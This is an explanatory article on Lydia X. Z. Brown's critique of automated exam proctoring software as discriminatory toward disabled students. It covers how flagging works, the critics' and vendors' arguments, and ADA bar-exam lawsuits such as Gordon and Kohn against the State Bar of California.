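# Lydia X. Z. Brown's critique of automated test proctoring software

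## How remote exam monitoring works and how it spread in 2020

In November 2020, Lydia X. Z. Brown, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a technology policy nonprofit in Washington, published an article about the software that colleges use to monitor students taking exams at home. Brown argued that this software discriminates against disabled students because it treats their movements, the breaks they need and the tools they use to read and write as signs of cheating. Many colleges had adopted the software that spring, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed their campuses.

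Brown came to the subject from disability advocacy. Their American University faculty page lists a degree in Arabic from Georgetown University and a law degree from Northeastern. Before CDT, they held a fellowship at the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law and chaired the Massachusetts Developmental Disabilities Council, according to a biography from the National Disability Institute, where they later directed public policy. At CDT they worked on disability rights and algorithmic fairness. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies* (2022), a report they wrote there with colleagues, includes an author note that mentions their work on algorithms in hiring and public benefits. Brown now uses the name Ly Xīnzhèn M. Zhǎngsūn Brown. The University of Washington's announcement of a May 2026 lecture, *What Does Law Mean in Crisis*, lists them as assistant teaching professor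 of disability studies at Georgetown and founding executive director of the Autistic People of Color Fund.

### Live, recorded and automated proctoring

Proctoring, or invigilation in British usage, means watching people during an exam to deter them from cheating. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides remote proctoring into three types. In live proctoring, a person watches the student through the webcam during the exam. In recorded proctoring, the system stores video and activity logs for someone to review afterwards. In automated proctoring, software marks, or "flags", events that look suspicious, and a person reviews them. A false flag is a flag on a student who was not cheating.

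Companies sell combinations of these. Proctorio, one of the larger firms, offers live proctoring with its automated system running in the background. It also offers "Live Pop-In", in which the software alerts a human proctor, who can then interrupt the exam. Few of its customers buy either add-on, and most rely on the software and their own instructors. Honorlock, a competitor, works in much the same way. UW-Madison's *Honorlock Accessibility and Usability Information (Student)* describes an automated system that the instructor programs through the session settings.

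### One exam from start to finish

In December 2020, a group of Democratic senators led by Richard Blumenthal wrote to Proctorio, ExamSoft and ProctorU with questions about fairness and privacy, as Insight Into Diversity's *Students Raise Concerns About Equity and Privacy of Online Exam Technology* reported. Proctorio (2021) was replying to people who suspected it of discrimination, so its assurances about accuracy need outside support. But its reply describes what the software records, and what the customer can switch on or off, in enough detail to follow an exam from start to finish.

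The instructor first chooses any combination of settings. An instructor can also make a second version of the same exam with different settings. In January 2021, Proctorio expected its customers to handle many accommodations this way. Accommodations are changes to an exam's rules or format that give a disabled person equal access. The company was still designing a way to change the settings for one student within a single exam. A college could also turn Proctorio off entirely for an individual student.

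The student installs a Chrome extension and goes through several checks. The webcam picture must be clear, and the room must be quiet enough for the software to distinguish talking from background noise. If the instructor has asked for proof of identity, the student holds a photo ID up to the camera. The instructor can compare the picture later, or, for an extra fee, a Proctorio employee can do it immediately and keep out anyone who does not pass. The software also tries to detect a face. After three failed attempts, a chat opens with a support agent, who can override the check.

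Next, the student scans the room by turning the camera through 360 degrees to show the desk and anyone else present, and the software stitches the video into a panorama for the instructor. The student may have to repeat the scan during the exam. Some courses added their own rules. The Washington Post's *Cheating-detection companies made millions during the pandemic. Now students are fighting back* (2020) describes more than 2,000 words of instructions for a linear algebra midterm at Wilfrid Laurier University in Ontario. Students had to show the webcam each item they might use for three seconds, set up a mirror to prove that nothing was attached to the screen, and shout into the microphone before going to the bathroom.

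The lock-down settings can then force the exam into full screen, limit the student to one monitor, and block new tabs, printing, right-clicking, and copying and pasting. A paid setting stops the student from re-entering the exam, so they have to finish in one sitting.

While the student works, Proctorio can record the webcam, the microphone, the screen and the web pages visited, each as a separate option. It analyzes the video using face detection, which checks how many faces are visible, if any, and gaze detection, which estimates which way the person is looking. Neither technique identifies the person, which would require facial recognition. Proctorio told the senators it did not use facial recognition, although some other companies sold face scanners for checking identity.

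The software flags events that may indicate cheating. If it detects no face, the student may have left the room, and if it detects two, someone may be helping. A turned head may mean that the student is reading something away from the device, and sounds may mean that someone off camera is giving answers. The company itself says that gaze detection cannot determine what a person is looking at. A student reading notes taped to a wall can therefore trigger the same flag as one who stares at the wall to think, or one whose head or eyes move involuntarily. The flag is a guess that the movement indicates cheating, and someone still has to check it.

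The Washington Post had published a longer list of triggers two months before the letter. It included unusual mouse movement, scrolling, clicking and typing, finishing too fast or too slowly, and sharing a network with another test taker. The newspaper also reported that Proctorio treats anything a student does differently from the rest of the class as an "abnormality". This may be the most consequential trigger for disabled students, since a disabled student may well be the only one in the class who works in a particular way.

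After the exam, the instructor receives the recordings, references to the flagged passages, and a suggested order in which to review the students. The instructor can set the weights behind that order, for instance by giving heavy use of websites a high weight and looking away from the screen a low one. According to the Post, flags and abnormalities raise a student's "suspicion level", which the student cannot see. The instructor or the institution decides whether anyone cheated, as Proctorio stressed throughout its letter.

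The final human review can go wrong too. *AI Proctoring*, a law journal article (Mita, 2023), opens with a student, Dana Jo, who read an exam question aloud. The software wrongly flagged this, and although a person made the final decision, Dana Jo received an academic infraction that put a scholarship at risk. The school expunged the infraction only after Dana Jo, acting alone, had contacted the administration and the software vendor.

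In the best-known case of 2020, Arielle G. Brown (not to be confused with Lydia Brown), a junior at North Carolina A&T State University, took an International Marketing exam in September while a program analyzed her behavior through the webcam. Afterwards the associate professor sent the class an angry email. She wrote in capitals that one student had made 776 head and eye movements in six minutes, and added that she would hate to have to write anyone up. Arielle Brown posted the email on Twitter, where it drew more than 100,000 likes. Neither the instructor nor the university answered the Post's questions.

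The figure is a little over two movements a second. It sounds damning mainly because there is nothing to compare it with. The quoted parts of the email don't include how many movements an ordinary student makes in six minutes of reading a screen, or how many of the 776 went anywhere near a set of notes. The Post does not report that the student was disabled or that anyone was punished, so the case is not direct evidence of disability discrimination. But it does show an instructor treating a raw count of movements as "negative behavior", the mistake that a student with a tic or a restless body has most reason to fear.

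Some students changed their behavior before the software flagged anything. Madison Tracy, a senior at Ohio State University with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had taken 18 exams under Proctorio. She told the Post that she had to remind herself each time that her ways of refocusing, such as stretching her arms or looking away, might count against her. Half her attention went to avoiding a wrong move, and an instructor could not undo that distraction by dismissing every flag later.

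### The growth of 2020

Remote proctoring was an established business before the pandemic, mainly for entrance exams, language tests and open online courses. Shea Swauger, a researcher at the University of Colorado Denver, spoke to representatives of Proctorio and ProctorU and estimated that the two companies together had automatically proctored about four million tests in 2018. The figure appears in *Our Bodies Encoded*, an April 2020 essay in Hybrid Pedagogy.

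Campuses began to close in March 2020, and *Snooping Where We Sleep* reports that more than 1,100 colleges and universities shut. Bay View Analytics' *Digital Learning Pulse Survey* (2020), which reached 641 American institutions in April, found that virtually all of them had to finish the term through some form of emergency distance learning and rely on faculty who had never taught online.

Educause, a nonprofit group in higher education, polled institutions the same month. According to *Remote Proctoring Surges during Covid*, 54 percent were already using online or remote proctoring services and another 23 percent were considering or planning to use them. Over half were worried about cost and about student privacy. 26 percent said they were using products that fell short of their own accessibility standards, so these buyers knew about the problem even in the first weeks. The 54 percent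 includes every type of remote proctoring, so it is a poor measure of how many colleges used automated monitoring.

Mike Olsen, Proctorio's chief executive, told the Post in November 2020 that he expected the company to monitor more than 25 million exams that year at more than 1,000 schools. That forecast was over six times the number of exams Proctorio and ProctorU together handled in 2018. In a letter to the senators two months later, he cited "over 500 partner institutions", including companies and government bodies. One partner may cover several schools, but neither source explains the difference. ProctorU said that it worked with more than 1,200 schools and had proctored 3.9 million exams over the past year.

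Colleges paid for this because they feared that unwatched exams would be worthless. Olsen warned of a "corona diploma" that employers would not trust, and some schools were paying his company roughly $500,000 a year. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, cited 247,000 "confirmed breaches of integrity", about 6 percent of the company's exams. The figure appears in the article without an explanation of who confirmed the breaches or how, and a firm that sells proctoring has an interest in the number. Academic integrity experts in Canada also reported rising misconduct as classes moved online, according to CBC News' *Post-secondary students call for changes to online exam rules* (2020). Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, told KQED that teachers with no experience of online exams panicked, and proctoring companies offered what looked like a solution.

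The University of California at Berkeley banned online proctoring over privacy and accessibility concerns. The College Board dropped its plan for a remotely proctored SAT, the college admissions exam, because students would have needed three uninterrupted hours of video-quality internet, which many could not guarantee. Meanwhile, several states moved their bar exams, the licensing tests for lawyers, onto monitored laptops.

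### Swauger's essays

Much of the disability-based case against the software had been published before Brown's article. Swauger made it in two essays in 2020, and Brown's later work cites both.

Swauger's April essay in Hybrid Pedagogy examines which students each setting would flag. A rule against leaving the camera's view flags students who need the bathroom often or have to take medication. Some people with neuromuscular disorders or spinal injuries cannot sit still for a long exam. Eye tracking may flag autistic students and students with nystagmus, a condition in which the eyes move involuntarily. The identity check can also be a barrier, since holding a card steady in a frame on a mirrored screen takes fine motor control. Swauger grants that a college can sometimes accommodate needs such as bathroom breaks, but objects that the default settings class anyone outside an able-bodied, neurotypical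 ideal as a threat.

Swauger also writes that developers train the software on recordings of people cheating and not cheating, from which it learns which bodies and behaviors to treat as suspicious. Proctorio's letter describes a simpler system that detects faces and gaze direction and lets the customer set the weights. The difference affects whether one would look for bias in the training data or in the rules. It does less to weaken the objection itself, because a rule that flags every turned head will flag a student who cannot keep still, even if the software was never trained on recordings of cheating.

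The essay also makes a larger claim that is harder to test. Swauger argues that proctoring software subjects students to a "Eugenic Gaze" while appearing to be neutral technology. Swauger borrows the phrase from the scholar Lennard J. Davis for a way of looking that measures bodies against an ideal and then corrects or excludes those that fall short. A reader can accept every practical point about bathrooms and eye movements and still find the comparison with eugenics too strong. The essay's tone is also stronger than its evidence supports. It reports one case from Swauger's own campus, a Black student whose face Proctorio had trouble detecting, and gives no count of flags on disabled students.

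In August, Swauger made the argument to a wider readership in MIT Technology Review (2020). The essay repeats the point about medical needs but puts more weight on privacy, citing room scans inside students' homes, recordings that professors can often download to their own computers, and student locations that professors can work out from internet addresses. In November, Swauger said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* that algorithms built to detect suspicious movement will inevitably flag disabled students.

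Swauger advised instructors to stop using the software and to set exams in which students draw on their own experience or apply ideas in unfamiliar contexts. Instructors who had to use it should at least explain the settings well before the test and promise to disregard any flag for behavior that the syllabus did not prohibit.

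## Brown's argument of November 2020 and the replies to it

Brown's article, *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students*, appeared on CDT's website on November 16, 2020, four days after the Washington Post reported the 776 head and eye movements. In the May 2022 report on surveillance technology, Brown and three CDT colleagues, Ridhi Shetty, Matthew Scherer and Andrew Crawford, cite the article for the claim that human proctors and automated systems are more likely to flag disabled students. They attribute this to "the ways disabled people already exist" and to what disabled people need to take a test.

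Brown explained the reasoning more fully in a podcast interview later in 2022, CSIS's *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington, and Shetty took part as well. The argument runs as follows:

1. The design of the software presumes a normal way for a body and brain to work, and therefore a normal way to sit, look and move during an exam.
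2. When a student departs from that norm, the software registers the difference and gives it a level of suspicion for someone to review.
3. Disabilities often cause such differences.
4. A disabled student therefore has to disclose the disability beforehand, in the hope of an accommodation that nobody guarantees, or prove afterwards that they did not cheat.

None of this requires anyone to intend harm. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *RFI Response* (2022), a submission to the White House about biometric technology, describes several ways ableism can enter a product. Ableism means treating some bodies and minds as normal or more valuable, to the disadvantage of disabled people. The training data may leave disabled people out, the design may rest on a judgment about their worth, or the developers may not think about disability. The last explanation seems the most likely for a rule that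 flags every turned head.

Brown's argument requires only that disabled students trigger more flags on average, but Brown sometimes made stronger claims. In *Lydia X. Z. Brown's Statement to the Federal Trade Commission* (September 2022), Brown said that students with conditions "ranging from ADD and bipolar to autism, blindness, and absent limbs" had an "exponentially higher likelihood" of being flagged, without giving a figure. Two months later, in *Disability Justice and Tech* (2022), an interview about algorithms in general, Brown said that disabled people fall outside the presumed norm "by definition". But many disabilities don't affect what a webcam records, and a student whose medication controls their epilepsy may sit an exam exactly like everyone else.

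Brown's statement to the commission also called the norm "arbitrarily defined". That is unfair to the designers, because people who read hidden notes have to look at them, even though honest students look away too.

### What can trigger a flag

Eye movement is the clearest example because some people's eyes move involuntarily. Courtney Bergan, who has a congenital condition that causes this, expected it to get their tests flagged and told Brown and colleagues so. Western Connecticut State University warns instructors that Proctorio's video tracking may flag students with visual impairments because it cannot track the focus of their eyes.

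Tics are sudden movements or sounds that people with conditions such as Tourette's syndrome make involuntarily. Brown and colleagues discuss vocal tics in connection with a different product, the microphones that some schools use to detect aggression. A ProPublica analysis had found that those devices reacted to laughter, coughing and closing locker doors. Exam software that flags noise has a similar weakness, because a vocal tic can trigger it just as a whispered answer can.

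Stimming is repetitive movement or sound, common among autistic people, that helps regulate attention or emotion. Unlike a tic, a student can sometimes suppress it. WCSU's guidance describes fidgeting and resting as possible side effects of a disability or ways of managing one. A student who keeps still to avoid a flag may lose something that helps them concentrate.

Breaks cause trouble because the camera cannot follow the student. Healthy Debate (2021), a Canadian health publication, listed leaving one's seat and repeatedly asking to use the bathroom among the behaviors that professors or software flag. CSIS's interview adds scratch paper to the list, and in it Shetty said that automated exams are far more rigid about such things than exams with a human proctor. A proctor in an exam hall can see a student walk to the door and come back, but a recording made at home shows the same empty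 chair whether the student is taking medication or looking something up.

Assistive technology, the tools that disabled people use to read, write or operate a computer, conflicts more directly with exam security. Brown and colleagues point out that exam rules may forbid students to speak aloud or open other programs, and dictation software can require both. They cite a 2020 survey by the National Disabled Law Students Association, in which students said the rules of monitored exams did not allow for their need for screen readers (software that reads on-screen text aloud), dictation and longer bathroom breaks.

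Some of these students may be stopped before the software can flag them. According to WCSU, screen reader users cannot scan their identity documents when an instructor has turned on certain Proctorio settings. Indiana University's *Proctoring and Equity* warns that some programs also look for suspicious keystroke patterns, which it calls another bias against disabled students. The argument about assistive tools has since spread to rules on AI. In *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, Morgan (2026) argues that many disabled students learn with the tools that universities now treat as a threat to academic integrity.

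The software also has to find a face. Brown and colleagues list people whose faces it may not find, including those with craniofacial conditions, albinism, tumors or a history of facial surgery, and people who use mobility devices. Most of the list is inference, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests facial recognition programs, does not test for disability bias. Brown and colleagues cite one study in which blind and low-vision people, all new to biometric apps, struggled to take usable selfies for a face database.

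Their main example is Kiana Caton, a Black law graduate who was preparing in 2020 to take a state bar exam monitored by ExamSoft. Other graduates with dark skin had taught her to keep a light shining on her face so that the software would not flag her. She planned to leave it on throughout the two-day exam, although it sometimes gave her a headache. Another examinee, an Arab American, reported trying at least 75 times to verify his identity, in several rooms and under various lights, without success.

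Brown and colleagues argue that pain and distraction would reduce Caton's chance of passing for reasons unrelated to her knowledge of the law. They do not say that she has a disability, so her case is mainly evidence about skin tone. It is also relevant to disability because the workaround uses bright light, which, as Shetty said in the CSIS interview, can cause pain for people with migraine or similar conditions. A Black student with migraines may therefore have to choose between being flagged by the software and getting a headache.

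Anxiety can do harm even if the software flags nothing. Brown and colleagues write that the mere presence of the technology can cause or worsen anxiety, "which is itself a disability". This overgeneralizes, since most people are nervous in exams and only some have an anxiety disorder. It also matters what the software is compared with. Healthy Debate reported that some students found online exams less stressful than three hours in a crowded gymnasium with instructors watching. Mita suggests that some may find software less "creepy" than a live stranger watching through the webcam.

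Kwapisz and colleagues recommend building calming routines into the software for anxious students, with or without disabilities. These might help with nerves, but they would not help a student like Madison Tracy, who worried that stretching or looking away might count against her.

### An invented class of 1,000 students

The numbers in this example are invented. They show what would happen if Brown were right that the software flags honest disabled students more often.

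Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are disabled, and that 5 percent of both disabled and nondisabled students cheat. The software flags 80 percent of the students who cheat, 30 percent of honest disabled students, and 10 percent of honest nondisabled students.

| | Disabled students | Other students | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Cheats | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Cheats flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
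| Honest students flagged | 57 | 76 | 133 |
| All students flagged | 65 | 108 | 173 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 30% | 23% |

Disabled students make up 20 percent of the class and 38 percent of the students the software flags. The software catches cheats equally well among disabled and other students, so a company that tested only its detection rate would find nothing wrong. But a flag on a disabled student is much weaker evidence of cheating than a flag on another student. An instructor who gives every flag the same weight will wrongly suspect disabled students more often.

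If reviewers cleared 90 percent of the false flags in each group, about six honest disabled students and eight other honest students would still face an accusation. That is 3 percent of honest disabled students and 1 percent of other honest students, so review would prevent most false accusations but leave the three-to-one gap.

To close the gap, reviewers would have to clear about 97 percent of the false flags on disabled students while clearing 90 percent of the rest. They might manage this if they knew which students were disabled and how their disabilities affected them. They could also do worse, because a recording of someone who keeps looking away may seem more suspicious than one of someone who coughed once. If they cleared only 80 percent of the false flags on disabled students, the gap would grow to six to one.

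All of this depends on the assumed rates of 30 and 10 percent. If the software flagged honest students at the same rate whether or not they were disabled, the reviewers would have no gap to preserve. Mita writes that disabled students receive a disproportionate number of flags, but cites only an article in Wharton Magazine for this. The triggers make some gap likely, but they don't show how large it is.

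### Replies from vendors and universities

Vendors reply that their software does not accuse anyone. As Proctorio told the senators, the instructor or institution decides whether a student cheated. Careful review would protect most of the 133 honest students flagged in the example, but it would not by itself make the system equally safe for disabled students.

Mita also gives reasons to doubt that the review will be careful. Reviewers cannot see how the system decides what to flag, which makes its flags hard to check. A flag may change how even an unbiased instructor sees a student, and a biased instructor can use it as a pretext. Schools often send students with too many flags to an academic board. Some record a failing grade until the board decides, which can take months even for students who are eventually cleared.

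Scott McFarland of ProctorU defended proctoring in a reply to critics quoted by Coda Story, writing that cheating had increased dramatically during the pandemic and that a fair and safe test environment was essential to equity and access. Honest disabled students also lose out when classmates cheat. Mita cites research in which students on proctored online quizzes finished sooner, scored lower and varied less than students on similar unproctored ones. This is what one would expect if proctoring reduced cheating, but anxiety could also lower scores.

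Shea Swauger, whom Mita quotes, asks whether a college cares more about students who will face discrimination or about students who might cheat. In the hypothetical class, the software catches 40 of the 50 students who cheat and puts 133 honest students under suspicion. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the college then does to those 133 students.

Some universities have tried to reduce that burden by telling staff how to use the flags. WCSU says instructors would need to ignore "false positives" from eye tracking when they review recordings of students with visual impairments. It also gives instructors Proctorio settings for students who need software to read the questions to them. Indiana University reminds instructors that any student may look up while thinking, put their head down in frustration or mumble a question. Brown University, which is unrelated to Lydia Brown,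 warns that instructors will have to do extra work to separate false flags from true ones, and that a flag is often not enough to prove misconduct.

WCSU and Indiana concede much of Brown's argument in this guidance, since both tell their own staff that the software may flag students because of a disability. But an instructor can disregard a student's eye movements only if they know about the eye condition, which usually means the student has had to disclose it. Students who have no diagnosis, or who would rather not tell a professor about one, get no protection. An instructor could avoid the problem by turning off gaze detection for the whole class, but would then miss any cheating it would have caught.

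### Human oversight, accuracy and a ban

Caitlin Chin, the host of the CSIS podcast, asked whether human oversight could have prevented discriminatory outcomes in areas such as proctoring. Shetty thought people should oversee every process that relies on an algorithm, and do much more than sign off on the final decision. Shetty wanted schools and companies to examine a tool and correct its risks before anyone buys it, keep reviewing it once it is in use, and refuse to use tools whose harms others have already documented. An instructor who reviews flags after an exam does only a small part of this.

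Brown and colleagues also wrote in the 2022 report that adding human review does not remove embedded bias, because schools have well-documented problems with racism and ableism. They were discussing the monitoring of students' social media. Their reasoning applies to exams only to the extent that the people who review flags share those biases.

A thorough check would have to measure the rates that the invented example assumes. Shetty explained that this is hard because many people do not disclose a disability for fear of stigma, some do not know they have one, and the same disability can look different from one person to the next. Brown added that disabled people have reason to distrust those who collect data about them. Mita's suggestion that bias in a machine may be easier to find than bias in a person therefore holds only if someone can collect the data. One way to collect it would be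 to pay disabled volunteers to sit mock exams, since the tester would know that none of them was cheating.

Brown also rejected the idea that a more accurate tool is necessarily better, using facial recognition as an example. Brown's face had unlocked another Asian person's phone. But a version without such errors would let police identify peaceful protesters more reliably.

Proctoring software that measured every eye movement perfectly would still flag a student whose eyes move involuntarily, and might do so more often. If the software could instead reliably recognize cheating, it would produce few false flags on anyone, and Brown's argument about the presumed norm would be much weaker. An objection to surveillance in students' homes would remain, but non-disabled students could make it just as well.

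In their 2022 report's recommendations on education, Brown and colleagues assume that schools will keep using various kinds of monitoring software. Before buying it, they say, a school should consult disabled people and have outside auditors check that it works as intended. After that, the school should test it often for discrimination. They also want schools to explain the monitoring, let students opt out of invasive systems, and hand out webcam shutters. They argue that proctoring systems may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, and they ask the Departments of Justice and Education for guidance on how disability law applies.

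Their most useful proposal for exams may be that schools make common accommodations, such as breaks, freely available, so that students don't have to explain why they need them. The right to opt out is worth less if the college doesn't offer another exam on equal terms.

The recommendations do not include a ban on automated proctoring. But when Chin asked in the CSIS interview whether some tools should be banned completely, Shetty answered that CDT had supported "a ban on automated proctoring programs". CDT had supported only a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, until strong protections were in place. Shetty also said that users of any such tool should at least look for discriminatory effects and reduce them, and stop using the tool if they cannot. The audits in the report fit that minimum, and a college could meet it without giving up proctoring.

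Shetty did not say whether the ban should extend to live remote proctoring. The 2022 report cites Brown's article for a claim about both human proctors and automated systems, and a student with a tic may look as suspicious to a stranger watching through a webcam as to the software.

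## Exam accommodations and the Americans with Disabilities Act

In the 2022 report, Brown and colleagues wrote that using proctoring systems "may also violate" the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main US law against disability discrimination. They cited the statute but no court decision about proctoring software. They also described the ADA as covering federally funded programs, but that is the role of an older law, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The error makes little difference to most colleges, which must obey both laws, but it matters for bar exams.

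### What the law requires of an exam

The rules depend on who gives the exam. Title II of the ADA covers state and local governments, including public universities and state bar examiners, whether or not they receive federal money. Title III covers private businesses that serve the public, including private colleges. Section 504 covers any program that receives federal financial assistance. Courts read Section 504 and Title II in much the same way, according to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in *Mogan v. State Bar of California*.

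To win under Title II, a person must have a disability and be qualified to take part in the program. They must also show that the public body excluded them, denied them its benefits or otherwise discriminated against them, and that it did so because of the disability.

A public body must make reasonable modifications to its rules where necessary to avoid discrimination, unless it can prove a defense. The two main defenses are that the change would fundamentally alter the program, as letting a candidate bring notes into a closed-book exam presumably would, and that it would impose an undue burden, meaning that it would cost too much or be too hard to administer.

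Exams for admission to a school or profession must meet a further standard. *Exams and Courses*, from the ADA National Network, explains that the results must reflect a person's aptitude or achievement, not their impairment. The organization must offer the exam in an accessible place and manner or make accessible alternative arrangements. It may request only the documents needed to show that an accommodation is necessary, and it must answer requests in good time. This standard clearly covers bar exams, but it is less clear whether it covers ordinary college midterms.

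### Bergan's LSAT and the law students' report

Courtney Bergan has post-traumatic stress disorder, low vision and Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, and expected their eye movements to get their tests flagged. They had already had trouble with a live proctor when they took the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) through ProctorU. Bergan had approval for extra time and for breaks between sections to eat, take medication and use the bathroom, but when they asked for a break, the proctor refused and told them to stay in view of the camera. By the last section, Bergan needed the bathroom so badly that they were clicking through answers just to finish, they told Brown and colleagues.

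If that is accurate, the last section measured how long Bergan could wait for a bathroom, a result the aptitude rule exists to prevent. A person made the mistake, so the case is evidence against remote proctoring in general, and better flagging software would not have helped. Bergan already had a legal right to the breaks as an accommodation, but the proctor did not honor it.

The National Disabled Law Students Association had collected similar concerns in July 2020, as several states prepared to hold bar exams online. Its report drew on the experiences of 281 students, 260 of whom had registered for remotely proctored bar exams. Washington Lawyer (2021), the magazine of the D.C. Bar, listed rules the students objected to, including restrictions on fidgeting, touching one's face, leaving the camera's frame and looking away from the computer.

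Individual complaints collected by an advocacy group show what it took to get an accommodation, though they can't show how often examiners refused one. Jordan Berger, an officer of the group who took New York's bar exam in 2020, asked a doctor to observe her fidgeting because she knew no other way to prove that she wasn't cheating. Tara Roslin, also of the group, applied for accommodations in three jurisdictions. New York would not accommodate her remotely. The District of Columbia arranged a different exam format and let her leave the screen to use the bathroom.

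### *Gordon v. State Bar of California*

California's bar examiners took the same position as New York's, and three candidates sued them on September 14, 2020, three weeks before the exam. The State Bar had granted accommodations to all three but would provide them only in person, despite the pandemic. One of their lawyers called this a "two-tiered system", according to Legal Aid at Work's *Test Takers with Disabilities Sue State Bar of California* (2020).

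The dispute was about three rules for remote candidates. The *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2020) records how many people could not comply with each rule and what the two sides proposed to do for those people.

| Rule for remote candidates | Candidates affected | Plaintiffs' alternative | State Bar's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
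| Stay in view of the webcam throughout each session | 17 needed bathroom breaks | Scan the bathroom that morning, announce each break on camera, and leave the laptop outside the door | It needed to watch the whole session to rule out cheating |
| Take the exam on screen | 79 needed paper | Send the exam by courier, or print it in front of a proctor, and watch the desk over Zoom | ExamSoft's software kept the questions secure |
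| Use no scratch paper for the essays | 7 needed it | Show a fixed number of blank pages to the webcam before each session | A webcam might miss hidden notes |

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the multiple-choice part of the exam, was open to a paper version taken at home, with a proctor in the room or on a secure video call. The State Bar replied that it had consulted several vendors and that none could guarantee a reliable system in time.

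Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler heard the case on September 30 and ruled the same day, five days before the exam. The plaintiffs wanted a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a full trial. To get one, they had to show, among other things, that they would probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order. Beeler found they had shown neither.

Beeler reasoned that the three rules applied to every remote candidate and did not single out disabled people. She also found that they did not disproportionately burden disabled candidates. Of 10,043 candidates, 9,600 would test remotely, including 462 with disability accommodations, and 443 would test in person, including 195 with accommodations. She pointed out that most of the people testing in person were not disabled, and that the State Bar had approved remote testing for 70 percent of candidates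 with accommodations.

Both statements are true, but they obscure the difference between candidates with accommodations and everyone else. About 30 percent of candidates with accommodations had to test in person or chose to, compared with fewer than 3 percent of other candidates. Some of these 195 candidates may have preferred a test center. But the three rules alone affected roughly 100 candidates, or about 15 percent of those with accommodations, more than five times the in-person testing rate for other candidates.

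To win, however, the plaintiffs had to show more than a disproportionate effect. They also had to show that the rules denied them meaningful access to the exam, and Beeler thought the in-person arrangements provided it. Each candidate would have a private hotel room, under a safety plan that an epidemiologist had helped write. She considered the harm speculative for the same reason, and noted that graduates could practice under a provisional license until June 2022 without passing the exam.

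Her strongest argument concerned time. Even if the rules were discriminatory, she wrote, new procedures for about 100 people would disrupt the exam and impose an undue burden. She acknowledged that the State Bar might be able to accommodate the plaintiffs at a later exam. Her argument is persuasive for the 79 people who needed paper exams, but much less so for the 17 who needed bathroom breaks. Those breaks did not require couriers, and the plaintiffs had told the court that the District of Columbia already allowed them.

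Security concerns do not always defeat a request for accommodation. In an earlier case, the National Conference refused to let Stephanie Enyart, who is legally blind, take the California bar exam with screen-reading and magnification software because it feared she could record the questions. She sued and won, as Courthouse News reported. Enyart needed specific software only for herself, whereas the *Gordon* plaintiffs wanted a new way of proctoring paper exams within days.

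Beeler also ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue the National Conference, because it had agreed to remote paper exams and the State Bar had made the decision. A proctoring company could try a similar defense, because its customers decide who cheated.

Brown and colleagues present the case as an example of legal challenges to biased proctoring. They describe it as pending in May 2022 and set out the plaintiffs' allegations, but leave out Beeler's refusal. The refusal was preliminary and concerned a single exam in an emergency, so it did not settle whether the rules were lawful. It still deserved a mention because it was the only decision on the merits in the case by the time of the exam.

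### *Kohn v. State Bar of California*

Benjamin Kohn's suit against the State Bar began two months before *Gordon* and lasted much longer. Kohn is autistic and has digestive and visual conditions. He had failed the exam three times, each time with some of the accommodations he wanted. For October 2020 he asked for more, including 150 percent extra time on the written sections and a 30-minute break for every 90 minutes of testing. In August, Judge Phyllis Hamilton refused to intervene because the examiners had not finished considering his requests (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2020). Two weeks later, the examiners granted the extra writing time, but not a private room or breaks when he chose.

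Only a small part of the case concerned remote testing. Kohn complained, as the *Gordon* plaintiffs had, that disabled candidates had to come in person to receive their accommodations. Hamilton dismissed the whole suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on October 27. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, she adopted Beeler's reasoning on the in-person requirement.

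Hamilton's main reason was the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally protects states from being sued in federal court. Congress can remove this immunity when it enforces the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees due process and equal protection. Hamilton held that nobody has a fundamental right to take the bar exam, that the State Bar had not violated Kohn's constitutional rights, and that he therefore could not claim damages under Title II. His Section 504 claim also failed, because the State Bar showed that it received no federal money.

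In December 2023, a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit confirmed that the State Bar shares California's immunity, as the agency announced in the State Bar of California's *Ninth Circuit Decision Confirms State Bar's Sovereign Immunity*. But in October 2024, three of the court's judges revived the Title II claims. Wardlaw (2024), in *Kohn v. State Bar of California*, explained that a court has to consider three questions for each claim:

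1. Which of the state's alleged acts violated Title II?
2. Did those acts also violate the Fourteenth Amendment?
3. If they violated only Title II, could Congress still remove the state's immunity for that kind of conduct?

Hamilton had concentrated on the second question. The third matters because Congress may forbid some constitutional conduct to prevent unconstitutional conduct, if the ban is proportionate to the problem. The judges told Hamilton to reconsider and to let Kohn amend his complaint. In a companion ruling, *Benjamin Kohn v. State Bar of California* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his Section 504 claim but revived a claim under California's civil rights law.

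No later decision in Kohn's case appears to have answered the three questions, but the court has since applied them in other cases. In January 2025, the Ninth Circuit (2025) sent back a suit by Terrence Brewer, a disabled veteran who alleged that the State Bar had refused him accommodations in retaliation for his complaints. In June, it ruled that a lawyer named Mogan had not adequately alleged a violation of Title II. Kim (2025) reported in *Calif. State Bar Is Immune From Atty's ADA Suit, 9th Circ. Says* that the dispute was about extra time to respond to disciplinary action.

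State immunity should be less of an obstacle for college students. A public university that accepts federal money gives up its immunity from claims under Section 504, so its students have a legal option that Kohn lacked. Damages may also be easier to get than they were in 2020. In March 2026, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, the Ninth Circuit held that people can recover damages under Title II for lost educational opportunities. A student who lost a place on a course through disability discrimination could cite that ruling.

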